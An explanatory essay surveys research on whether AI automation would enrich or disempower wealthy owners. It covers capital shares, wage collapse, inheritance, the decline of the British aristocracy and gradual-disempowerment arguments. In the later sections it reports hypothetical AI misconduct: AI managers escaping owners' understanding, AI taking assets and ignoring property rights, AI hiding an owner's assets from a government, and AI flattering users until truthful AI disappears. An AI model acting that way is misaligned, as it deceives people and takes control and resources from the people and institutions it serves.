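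Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, makes a different objection. He finds it plausible that AI will raise the capital share, but thinks the share could settle at 60% or 70%. To approach 100%, capital would have to keep growing faster than labour income forever. Its return would then have to stay above the return savers demand plus depreciation, the value machines lose each year. Rapid progress raises depreciation by making equipment obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

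The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital substitutes for labour in a world where it has already replaced labour. That is a fair point about such a world, but Albrecht is mostly concerned with the decades before it. For today's professionals, the difference between a capital share of 70% and one of 100% matters less than it sounds, since both are far above the historical range of 20% to 40% in rich countries.

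### Saving, private investments and inheritance

Full automation by itself would raise inequality and then keep it high. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, is about 42 for American incomes before redistribution and 75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 75. But richer and poorer people hold different assets. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares held by American households.

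Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing after that because some people save more than others. For example, two heirs each have $10 million and earn 10% a year. One spends half of her return and the other spends a tenth. After 50 years the first has about $115 million and the second about $744 million. Today, enough saving like the second heir's would eventually lower returns and raise wages, but under full automation it would not.

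Imas objects that rich people have usually wanted admiration as well as money, and have spent fortunes on things such as libraries. Patel answers that they did so partly because they were going to die. Trammell adds that a few people who never tire of accumulating would be enough, because they would end up with most of the wealth. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, could sell his Meta shares and spend the money, but instead lets the company build data centres.

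The rich may also earn higher returns. New firms often grow fastest while they are private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value.

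This is the weakest part of their argument, and Trammell has since softened it. He told Patel that, excluding tiny firms, private companies make up well under a fifth of the market value of American companies. He expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon, and guessed that AI would make it easier for small investors to buy into the whole economy.

Inheritance would matter more because people could no longer build up savings from wages. A child's wealth would depend on how much her parents had and how much of it they passed on, and a family that spent its fortune could almost never rebuild it. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending too fast. Mowshowitz doubts that inheritance would matter at all, since AI that powerful would probably have cured ageing. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but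 he mainly objects to their assumption that people would still own the capital, which depends on whether property stays secure.

Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital to limit inequality. Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying it. If savers insist on a 5% return after tax, capital taxed at 50% of its returns must earn 10% before tax. Firms then use less capital, and wages fall. His argument is strong while machines still need workers, but it fails if capital replaces labour perfectly, because wages then no longer depend on the amount of capital.

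### When wages would fall

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study the period before full automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As AI improves, machines can do tasks that need more computing, and people crowd into the tasks that remain.

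In the model in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), as in other task models, automation lowers wages by displacing workers and raises them by increasing productivity. Here it also encourages investment, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. The paper calls this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and warns that wages can fall even if full automation never happens.

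If machines can do a fraction Φ of tasks, labour stays scarce only while capital per worker is above Φ/(1 − Φ). With ten units of capital per worker, that ends when machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with that much capital, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. A professional's pay could therefore rise for years as AI improved, leading her to conclude wrongly that her income was safe.

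They simulate four scenarios, two of which use the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI could arrive in 5 to 20 years:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
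| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks soon, but some never | Collapse, then start rising again around year 9 |

Under their settings, the collapse leaves wages about 64% below their starting level. The return on capital, after 10% depreciation, rises from about 6% a year to 40%. If depreciation were 30%, as Albrecht suggests for AI hardware, the return would still be 20%, and long-run growth would be 8% a year instead of 18%. Capital would therefore keep accumulating in this model despite obsolescence. But the result depends on an assumed productivity of capital, which nobody can yet measure for an economy of robots that build robots.

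Albrecht also mentions land as a possible limit. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, capital eventually stops growing and labour keeps some share of income, but wages do worse than without the fixed resource. Even with business-as-usual automation, wages peak after about ten years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

Korinek and Suh find two exceptions that matter for people at the top. First, if society reserved enough jobs for humans, such as judge and priest, wages would keep growing. Second, if some workers are harder for machines to replace than others, a shrinking group of "superstars" would earn more and more while most workers' pay collapsed. The best chief executives might belong to that group for a time.

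### Wages after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic about wages but not about the labour share. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, which may include energy production, science and decision making, is essential for growth. Supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. As computing power expands, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. Firms may leave some supplementary work to people because their computers have better uses.

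People can still earn money in either kind of work, but no more than the cost of the computing that would replace them. If it takes $40 of computing to reproduce an hour of a chief executive's work, no firm will pay her more than $40 an hour, however large the economy becomes. That limit could be very low. In CEO-Bench, the best run used about $265 of AI over 500 simulated days, although the agent did only part of a chief executive's job.

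Since computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, the labour share falls towards zero, though this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match 8 billion people. AI that needed less computing than a brain would match them sooner.

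Restrepo also proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and earn what they used to. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulation, mostly because the starting point is different. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy in which people do everything without computing power. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, wages fall from what people earn with today's machines to exactly what they would earn without any machines, which is far less. Workers who set up a zone without AI would have to bid for equipment and land against firms that could use them with AI. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to make them more plentiful.

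The guarantee also applies to workers as a group, not to each occupation. Wages change gradually if computing power limits automation, but if nobody yet knows how to automate a task, pay for it can fall suddenly when someone works out how. A lawyer whose only remaining task is arguing in court could earn a large premium until AI could do that too, and then lose it at once.

### Would owners run out of customers?

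People sometimes argue that owners would lose too, because displaced professionals would stop buying what their companies sell. Saint-Paul (2025) models this argument formally in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*. In the model, everyone buys goods in the same order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Mass production needs skilled staff, so it is profitable only if a good has enough customers. AI then replaces all the skilled staff.

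Suppose ten goods each cost $5,000 a year. An unskilled worker with $25,000 buys the first five, and a skilled worker with $50,000 buys all ten. If AI reduces the skilled worker's income to $25,000, almost nobody buys the last five goods and their producers lose their profits. The producers of the first five keep every customer and no longer have to pay skilled staff.

The owners therefore have opposing interests. A company that sells luxuries to the middle class might support a basic income, or even limits on AI, to keep its customers. A company that sells necessities would only pay more tax. In Saint-Paul's model, if companies compete to buy political influence, the producers of necessities outbid the others and prevent any redistribution. Without redistribution, owners as a group still earn higher profits with AI than without it.

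Saint-Paul's model also leaves out most of what owners do with their money. It assumes that owners are too few for their purchases to matter to any mass producer, and it includes no investment. Imas and Trammell discussed a similar prediction, a widely read scenario by Citrini in which white-collar layoffs shrink the economy. Imas worked out that this would happen only if owners reached a point where they wanted to buy nothing more and also left the money uninvested. He and Trammell consider this very unlikely while AI is making new investments profitable.

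If professionals lose $100 billion in pay and profits rise by the same amount, total spending need not fall. Owners might spend $30 billion on themselves and put $70 billion into data centres. A chain of restaurants near law offices would still lose its customers, while builders and chip makers would gain some. A recession is possible if layoffs come much faster than new investment, and Imas accepts that rapid automation could put many people out of work for a time. But owners as a whole are unlikely to face a lasting collapse in demand. A founder whose entire fortune is in the restaurants faces more danger than a shareholder with an index fund.

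### What executives and founders would keep

Income can come from labour even when it is paid in shares. A typical large-company chief executive receives most of her pay in shares, but she gets new ones only while she has the job, so each year's award is labour income. Shares she would forfeit by leaving early count as labour income, like her salary. Once shares are fully hers, the dividends and any rise in price are capital income, which she keeps if AI replaces her.

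A founder's profit is harder to divide between labour and capital. Smith and colleagues estimate that roughly three quarters of owners' profit comes from their own work. If that share applies to a founder who makes $2 million a year in profit, she earns about $1.5 million from her work and $500,000 from the capital in the firm.

To replace the lost income from work, the return on a person's assets would have to rise by that income divided by the value of the assets. In these examples, everyone earns 6% on their assets before AI. The executive's pay is the S&P 500 median, and the other figures are invented:

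| | Yearly income from work | Assets | Return needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyer | $150,000 | $50,000 | 306% |
| Chief executive | $17.5 million | $40 million | 50% |
| Founder | $1.5 million | $8 million | 25% |
| Retired shareholder | None | $1 million | 6% |

If AI ended all their work and returns rose to 40%, as in Korinek and Suh's simulation, the founder would be better off, but the chief executive would lose about a fifth of her income and the lawyer 87%. With faster obsolescence and a 20% return, the founder would lose too. The retired shareholder would gain in both cases.

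These calculations favour the founder because they assume her assets keep their value without her. If customers came for her judgement, the firm's offices and equipment may be worth much less than $8 million once everyone can get the same judgement from AI. The executive has a similar problem if most of her wealth is in one company's shares.

Founding a company is also one of the few ways people without inherited wealth can become very rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems can be entrepreneurs, because the systems' owners would collect the profits and leave the systems to their heirs. Investors would then no longer need people who have good ideas but no money.

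## Would ownership keep the wealthy rich and in control?

According to the fifth premise, ownership would not protect even an investor who could replace founders with AI.

Whether ownership would protect a wealthy person depends on whether she wants to keep her absolute wealth, her relative wealth (the share of all assets that she owns) or her control over what she owns. Suppose the world's assets grow tenfold, from $500 trillion to $5,000 trillion, while her fortune grows from $1 billion to $5 billion. Her absolute wealth has risen fivefold, but her relative wealth has halved. If AI runs her companies and she can't follow what it does, she may also have lost control while becoming much richer. Writers who disagree about the future of the rich are often talking about different items on this list.

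### Why AI might entrench existing fortunes

Rudolf Laine makes the main case for entrenchment in the essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. He starts by observing that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and it employs nearly as many people, yet SpaceX has been far more successful. Laine argues that rich people often can't tell who is talented, and that the best people may care more about their work than their pay. A brilliant engineer can also work for only one company at a time, whereas a company could run as many copies of a brilliant AI system as it could pay for.

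Money would then buy results directly, and people without money would lose their main way of competing with those who have it. A venture fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI without looking for founders. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* points out that if everyone also had equally good investment advice, all fortunes would grow at the same rate. At 20% a year, both $1 million and $1 billion grow about 38-fold in 20 years, and the billionaire is still a thousand times richer. But Trammell and Patel's point about saving implies that the fortunes of heirs who spend little would grow faster than others.

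Laine doesn't expect politics to undo the owners' advantage, because large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, plagues or the collapse of states. His best case is a society like a richer and less equal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives comfortably but hardly anyone can move up in society.

One reader objected that big companies with every advantage already lose to newcomers. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had far more money and data than OpenAI or Anthropic, but both caught up with it. This is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence against Laine, because those startups caught up by attracting talented people, and he is describing a time when talent can be bought.

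If Laine is right, the rich would keep their absolute wealth and their position relative to other people, but he doesn't claim that they would keep their position relative to AI.

### How owners could lose their share

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks ownership would not keep the wealthy rich and in control. His 2024 essay, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity with the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. Millidge offers several explanations for this decline, none of which requires anyone to break the law.

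The most valuable kind of capital can change. Farmland had been the main form of wealth for centuries, but factories and railways earned much higher returns, and industrialists who started with one small mill could reinvest their profits until they overtook the landowners. People whose fortunes are in office buildings could be overtaken in the same way if AI led most new wealth to come from computing power or from kinds of assets that don't exist yet.

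It is hard for an owner to avoid this by investing a little in everything, because index funds hold listed companies, while much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones. Suppose listed companies grow from $100 trillion to $300 trillion while private companies worth another $300 trillion appear. An investor with a millionth of the stock market now has $300 million instead of $100 million, but she owns only a two-millionth of all company wealth. When the new companies list their shares, she can buy them only at their full price.

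Owners also fail to collect all the value that other people create with their capital. A feudal landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that left the tenant little more than enough to live on. A factory owner might have been willing to pay £1,000 a year for the same field, but a landlord who knew nothing about factories might have asked for only £150, leaving the factory owner the other £850. Investors who don't understand an AI business could undercharge for their capital in the same way.

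Managers know more than owners about how a business works. Shareholders already have little say in large companies, as Means found in 1929. Millidge expects AI managers to be faster, better informed and harder to understand than human ones, so people could lose practical control of the economy long before they stopped owning most of it.

### A leak of 1%

Even a small leak adds up. If the original owners lose 1% of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, after n rounds they hold

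share = 0.99^n

of what they started with. The share halves after about 69 rounds and falls to a tenth after about 229. Millidge thinks the real leak is far larger, because existing owners probably capture less than half of the value in a growing economy today. He also expects rapid growth to shorten each round.

The result depends heavily on what leaks. The formula takes 1% of everything the owners have. If newcomers instead get 1% of the new wealth, and each round doubles the economy, the halving takes 138 rounds. The table shows the outcome after ten doublings, if the owners reinvest everything they earn:

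| Newcomers' part of the return on the owners' capital | Owners' share of the economy | Owners' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 5.6% | 58 times |

In the last row, the owners are 58 times richer, though they have lost nearly all their relative wealth. Millidge expects a similar outcome, in which people who invest well probably live better than they do now while humanity's share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

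The formula also assumes that none of the newcomers' share returns to the original owners. If taxes or humans' investments in the newcomers' businesses returned 1% of that share each round, the owners' share would settle at half instead of heading to zero. If they returned 3%, it would settle at three quarters. A modest tax could therefore stop the decline, provided the owners or their governments could still collect it.

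### Who would own what leaks?

The newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to keep what they earned, and today they can't, because software is not a legal person. A company is a legal person, and AI can run one, but the company still has human owners. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, notes that the owner of such a company would not naturally let AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own goals, though it also accepts that AI might come to control a large part of the economy. Even a business with no known owner might end up belonging to a person. Fagan, discussing AI whose ownership nobody can trace, quotes an old principle that what belongs to no one becomes the property of whoever takes it first.

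An AI agent could get around these limits by persuading or paying someone to hold a bank account for it, or a country could grant AI systems property rights to attract their business. But competition alone gives owners little reason to let AI keep the profits. As Christiano argued about the production web, a fully automated company could keep up with its rivals and still work for its shareholders. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build agents that work for themselves. He thinks they are more likely to come from mistakes, malicious people or owners slowly allowing AI more autonomy.

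Loyal AI would also weaken the comparison with the aristocracy. One reader of Millidge's essay pointed out that it would be as if aristocrats with 60% of the capital had also had 60% of the industrialists working solely to enrich them. Those aristocrats would have known as much about factories as anyone else.

Today's owners would lose just as much if their wealth passed to other people as if it passed to AI, and losing it to other people is more likely. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country where foreigners gradually acquire the capital after automation. If profits from pricing power reach a quarter of the country's output and the government doesn't tax them, foreigners end up with about 80% of its capital. A levy on digital services, combined with a withholding tax, reduces that to a little over 40%. Such a shift would upset Laine's frozen ranking even if people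 still owned every asset.

### What happened to the British aristocracy

The history of British landowners supports only part of Millidge's comparison. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) used probate records, which show what people left when they died, to track the wealth of hereditary peers (nobles who inherit their titles). It found that their wealth began to decline only after the First World War, more than a century after the first factories. An earlier study of probate records, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), found no fall during the agricultural depression of the late nineteenth century, when many historians had thought the decline began. Serious losses began only with the Second World War.

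In today's money, peers' average wealth at death fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million, according to The Conversation.

Bond and Morton found no link between aristocrats' wealth and the price of farmland, which suggests that aristocrats did not lose out because they held the wrong kind of capital. Their share of wealth shrank along with that of other rich people. The share of British wealth held by the richest 1% fell from around 70% in about 1900 to below 20% in the 1980s. Governments had also given peerages to businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed families, but that difference disappeared over time, so fortunes from industry were no safer than fortunes from land.

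Taxes are a more likely cause. The top rate of inheritance tax was 8% in 1894, 40% by 1920, 65% by 1941 and 80% after the Second World War. An estate that paid 80% at two deaths in a row would keep 4% of its value. Many families avoided paying that much by giving assets away early or placing them in trusts. These probate figures leave out those assets and so exaggerate the decline. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* cites an estimate by Neil Cummins that hidden wealth accounts for 20% to 32% of the fall among the richest Britons up to 1992.

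Some aristocrats stayed rich for other reasons. The wealthiest had assets that were easier to sell than farmland, and from the 1880s they put much of the money from these sales into shares. Others kept their land. The historian J. V. Beckett reports that in 1980 half of the large landowners still had all or much of the core estate their families had owned a century earlier. Since the 1980s, peers' average wealth at death has returned to Victorian levels after adjusting for inflation, but it remains lower than it was then relative to the wealth of the rest of the country.

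Britain's aristocrats lost political control much earlier. In 1909 the House of Lords, where hereditary peers had most of the seats, rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. In 1911, after two general elections, Parliament took away the Lords' power to block such budgets. In 1999 it removed most of the hereditary peers. The aristocracy still had most of its money when it lost its veto, and heavier taxes followed. This order suggests that owners in an AI economy should worry at least as much about the government as about new forms of capital.

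The comparison is limited because it covers one country and because AI systems, unlike the people who defeated the Lords, can't vote. British landowners also had generations to adapt, which owners might not have if AI made the economy double every few years.

### Could a state take the owners' wealth?

Fernando Borretti, in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, expects the threat to owners to come from the state. He imagines an economy in which AI and robots do all the work and a few people own the companies. The state enforces their property rights, so it can also change them. The AI doesn't need the owners, and the government can instruct it directly. When a war comes and the government wants the factories, the owners can complain or sue, but they have no army. The state arrests them and takes their shares, and the AI systems keep running the factories under a board of generals and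 politicians.

States respect property today partly because people who expect the government to take what they build tend to build less or leave. Borretti accepts this but argues that it stops being true when AI does the building, because AI will work just as hard for a new owner. That assumes the AI obeys whoever holds the shares. An AI system loyal to its original owner might hide assets or move them abroad before the government could seize them. Seizure would also end the competition between owners that shows which investments are worth making, and nobody knows whether a government's AI could plan an economy well without it.

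Property also has many defenders besides billionaires. Judges, generals and legislators own shares, and so do millions of people with pensions. But a government could take shares from only the richest people. In the United States, the richest 1% own more than half of the publicly traded shares that households hold.

War makes seizure easier, but wartime governments have often taken control of firms without taking ownership. In 1944 American soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office after he defied a wartime labour order. The shareholders kept their shares and got the company back after the war. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills, but the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. These cases count against the claim that war would quickly wipe out owners in a country with strong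 courts. However, the government did not fear for its survival in either case, and whatever the court decided, Truman needed the steelmakers' managers and workers to keep the mills running.

The weakest step in the argument is Borretti's assertion that the rich have little political power, for which he gives no evidence. Wealth buys lobbyists, newspapers and access to politicians, though these may not be enough against a determined government. British peers had their own house of Parliament but failed to stop a tax on their land. Russian police arrested the country's richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003, and a state oil company later acquired most of his firm's assets. Other Russian billionaires kept their wealth by staying loyal to the government, which left them with little control.

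Expropriation would threaten everything an owner has, including the absolute wealth that Millidge expects her to keep. The politicians who took the factories would gain control of them, at least at first, but Borretti thinks they would be the next to lose it. In a conflict between states, people are the slowest part of any decision, so governments that left more decisions to AI would have the advantage, as companies would in the production web.

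AI might also take the assets for itself. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that a capable enough system could disregard human property rights and set people's incomes at any level, including zero. The paper assumes this will not happen, because taxes and benefits would be irrelevant if it did.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Borretti's argument about owners also applies to everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but they also do so without trying. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people healthy, educated and fairly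 content. As AI takes over those roles, the reasons weaken, even if nobody intends any harm.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on pay. If a tenth of workers go on strike for a year, the government loses about 8% of its revenue and has to take their demands seriously. If those taxes supply only 5% of revenue and AI companies supply the rest, the same strike costs the government 0.5%. The strikers can still vote, but they have lost one way to pressure the government between elections.

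The best real-world evidence comes from "rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states depend less on their citizens, and that people who pay little tax take less part in politics. Rulers still share the money with important supporters, including the army, because they could be overthrown otherwise. An AI army would remove even that constraint, and it would not refuse orders out of sympathy for a crowd, as human soldiers sometimes have.

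The evidence is suggestive at best. Norway has a lot of oil and has remained a stable democracy, probably because it was already one when it found the oil. That gives some hope that countries with strong institutions could keep them, but Norway still needs its citizens to work, fight and run the government.

Owners, like workers, have bargaining power because they are needed. A government that taxes them too heavily risks closed factories and lost investment. It would have less reason to compromise if automation let it run the factories without them. Owners who supported automation to weaken their workers' bargaining power could therefore end up with less influence over the government.

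Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while AI makes more of the decisions and controls more of the resources. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. An investor whose income tripled while the prices of those resources rose tenfold could find it harder to meet her basic needs, though owning some of the land would reduce that risk.

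Redistribution would help people without assets, but it would give the government power over them. If most citizens lived on payments funded by AI profits, they would rely on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

### Would owners notice and step in?

Tom Davidson gives the main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if wages disappear, people would still own the capital and receive the income from it, and they could have AI invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between them might push those wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. The dozens of people who control the leading states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were heading for disaster. Davidson doesn't see why they would then keep competing until they lost everything.

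He accepts that most people could lose power this way, but he expects that power to go to a small group of owners and officials. He guesses that everyone losing power while AI does what its users want is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues other goals. On this view, gradual change is bad for professionals with few savings but could be very good for billionaires.

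In a 2025 reply in the comments, a co-author of the paper pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. But the restriction kept out AI systems at least as firmly as people, so it better explains how some people get ahead of others than how AI gets ahead of everyone.

The reply about property is stronger. Davidson asked why owners would depend more on the state's protection than they do now. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but after full automation she couldn't, so a single seizure of her savings would ruin her permanently. The same would apply to the consultant with the $2 million firm if she had sold it and was living on the proceeds.

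Kulveit also questioned whether formal power would still give owners actual control. British tax officials collect revenue in the king's name, as they did in the thirteenth century. The king had a large say in how to spend it then, but he has almost none now. An owner could likewise receive reports and sign resolutions for companies that no longer depended on her decisions. But another commenter noted that kings resisted losing their power. Charles I was executed after losing a war with Parliament, and James II was deposed. Owners who saw their control slipping would probably resist too, so they are less likely to all lose it without noticing.

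Good advice may not be enough to keep owners in control. Political leaders already choose bad advisers when better ones are available. An owner might also knowingly accept an arrangement that kept her rich for a hundred years and left AI in charge afterwards. Davidson tried to make the strongest version of this argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In it, people come to prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling truthful AI because it makes them look bad, and the few owners who want honest warnings control too little to change anything. He still thinks this is unlikely, partly because companies would have strong reasons to keep truthful AI for their own use.

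His objection is therefore strongest when control rests with a few people who have reliable AI and can agree among themselves. It is much weaker for a retired shareholder, whose few hundred shares give her an income but no influence over whether the government continues to protect it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that could slow or reverse it, such as protest movements and organised political opposition. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, owners who expected expropriation might move their assets abroad years before any government planned it, and a government that saw the money leaving might seize what remained. Workers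 who expected to become unnecessary might demand a share of the capital while they could still strike for it. The struggle over who owns AI could therefore begin well before AI makes anyone unnecessary, while governments still need both workers and owners.
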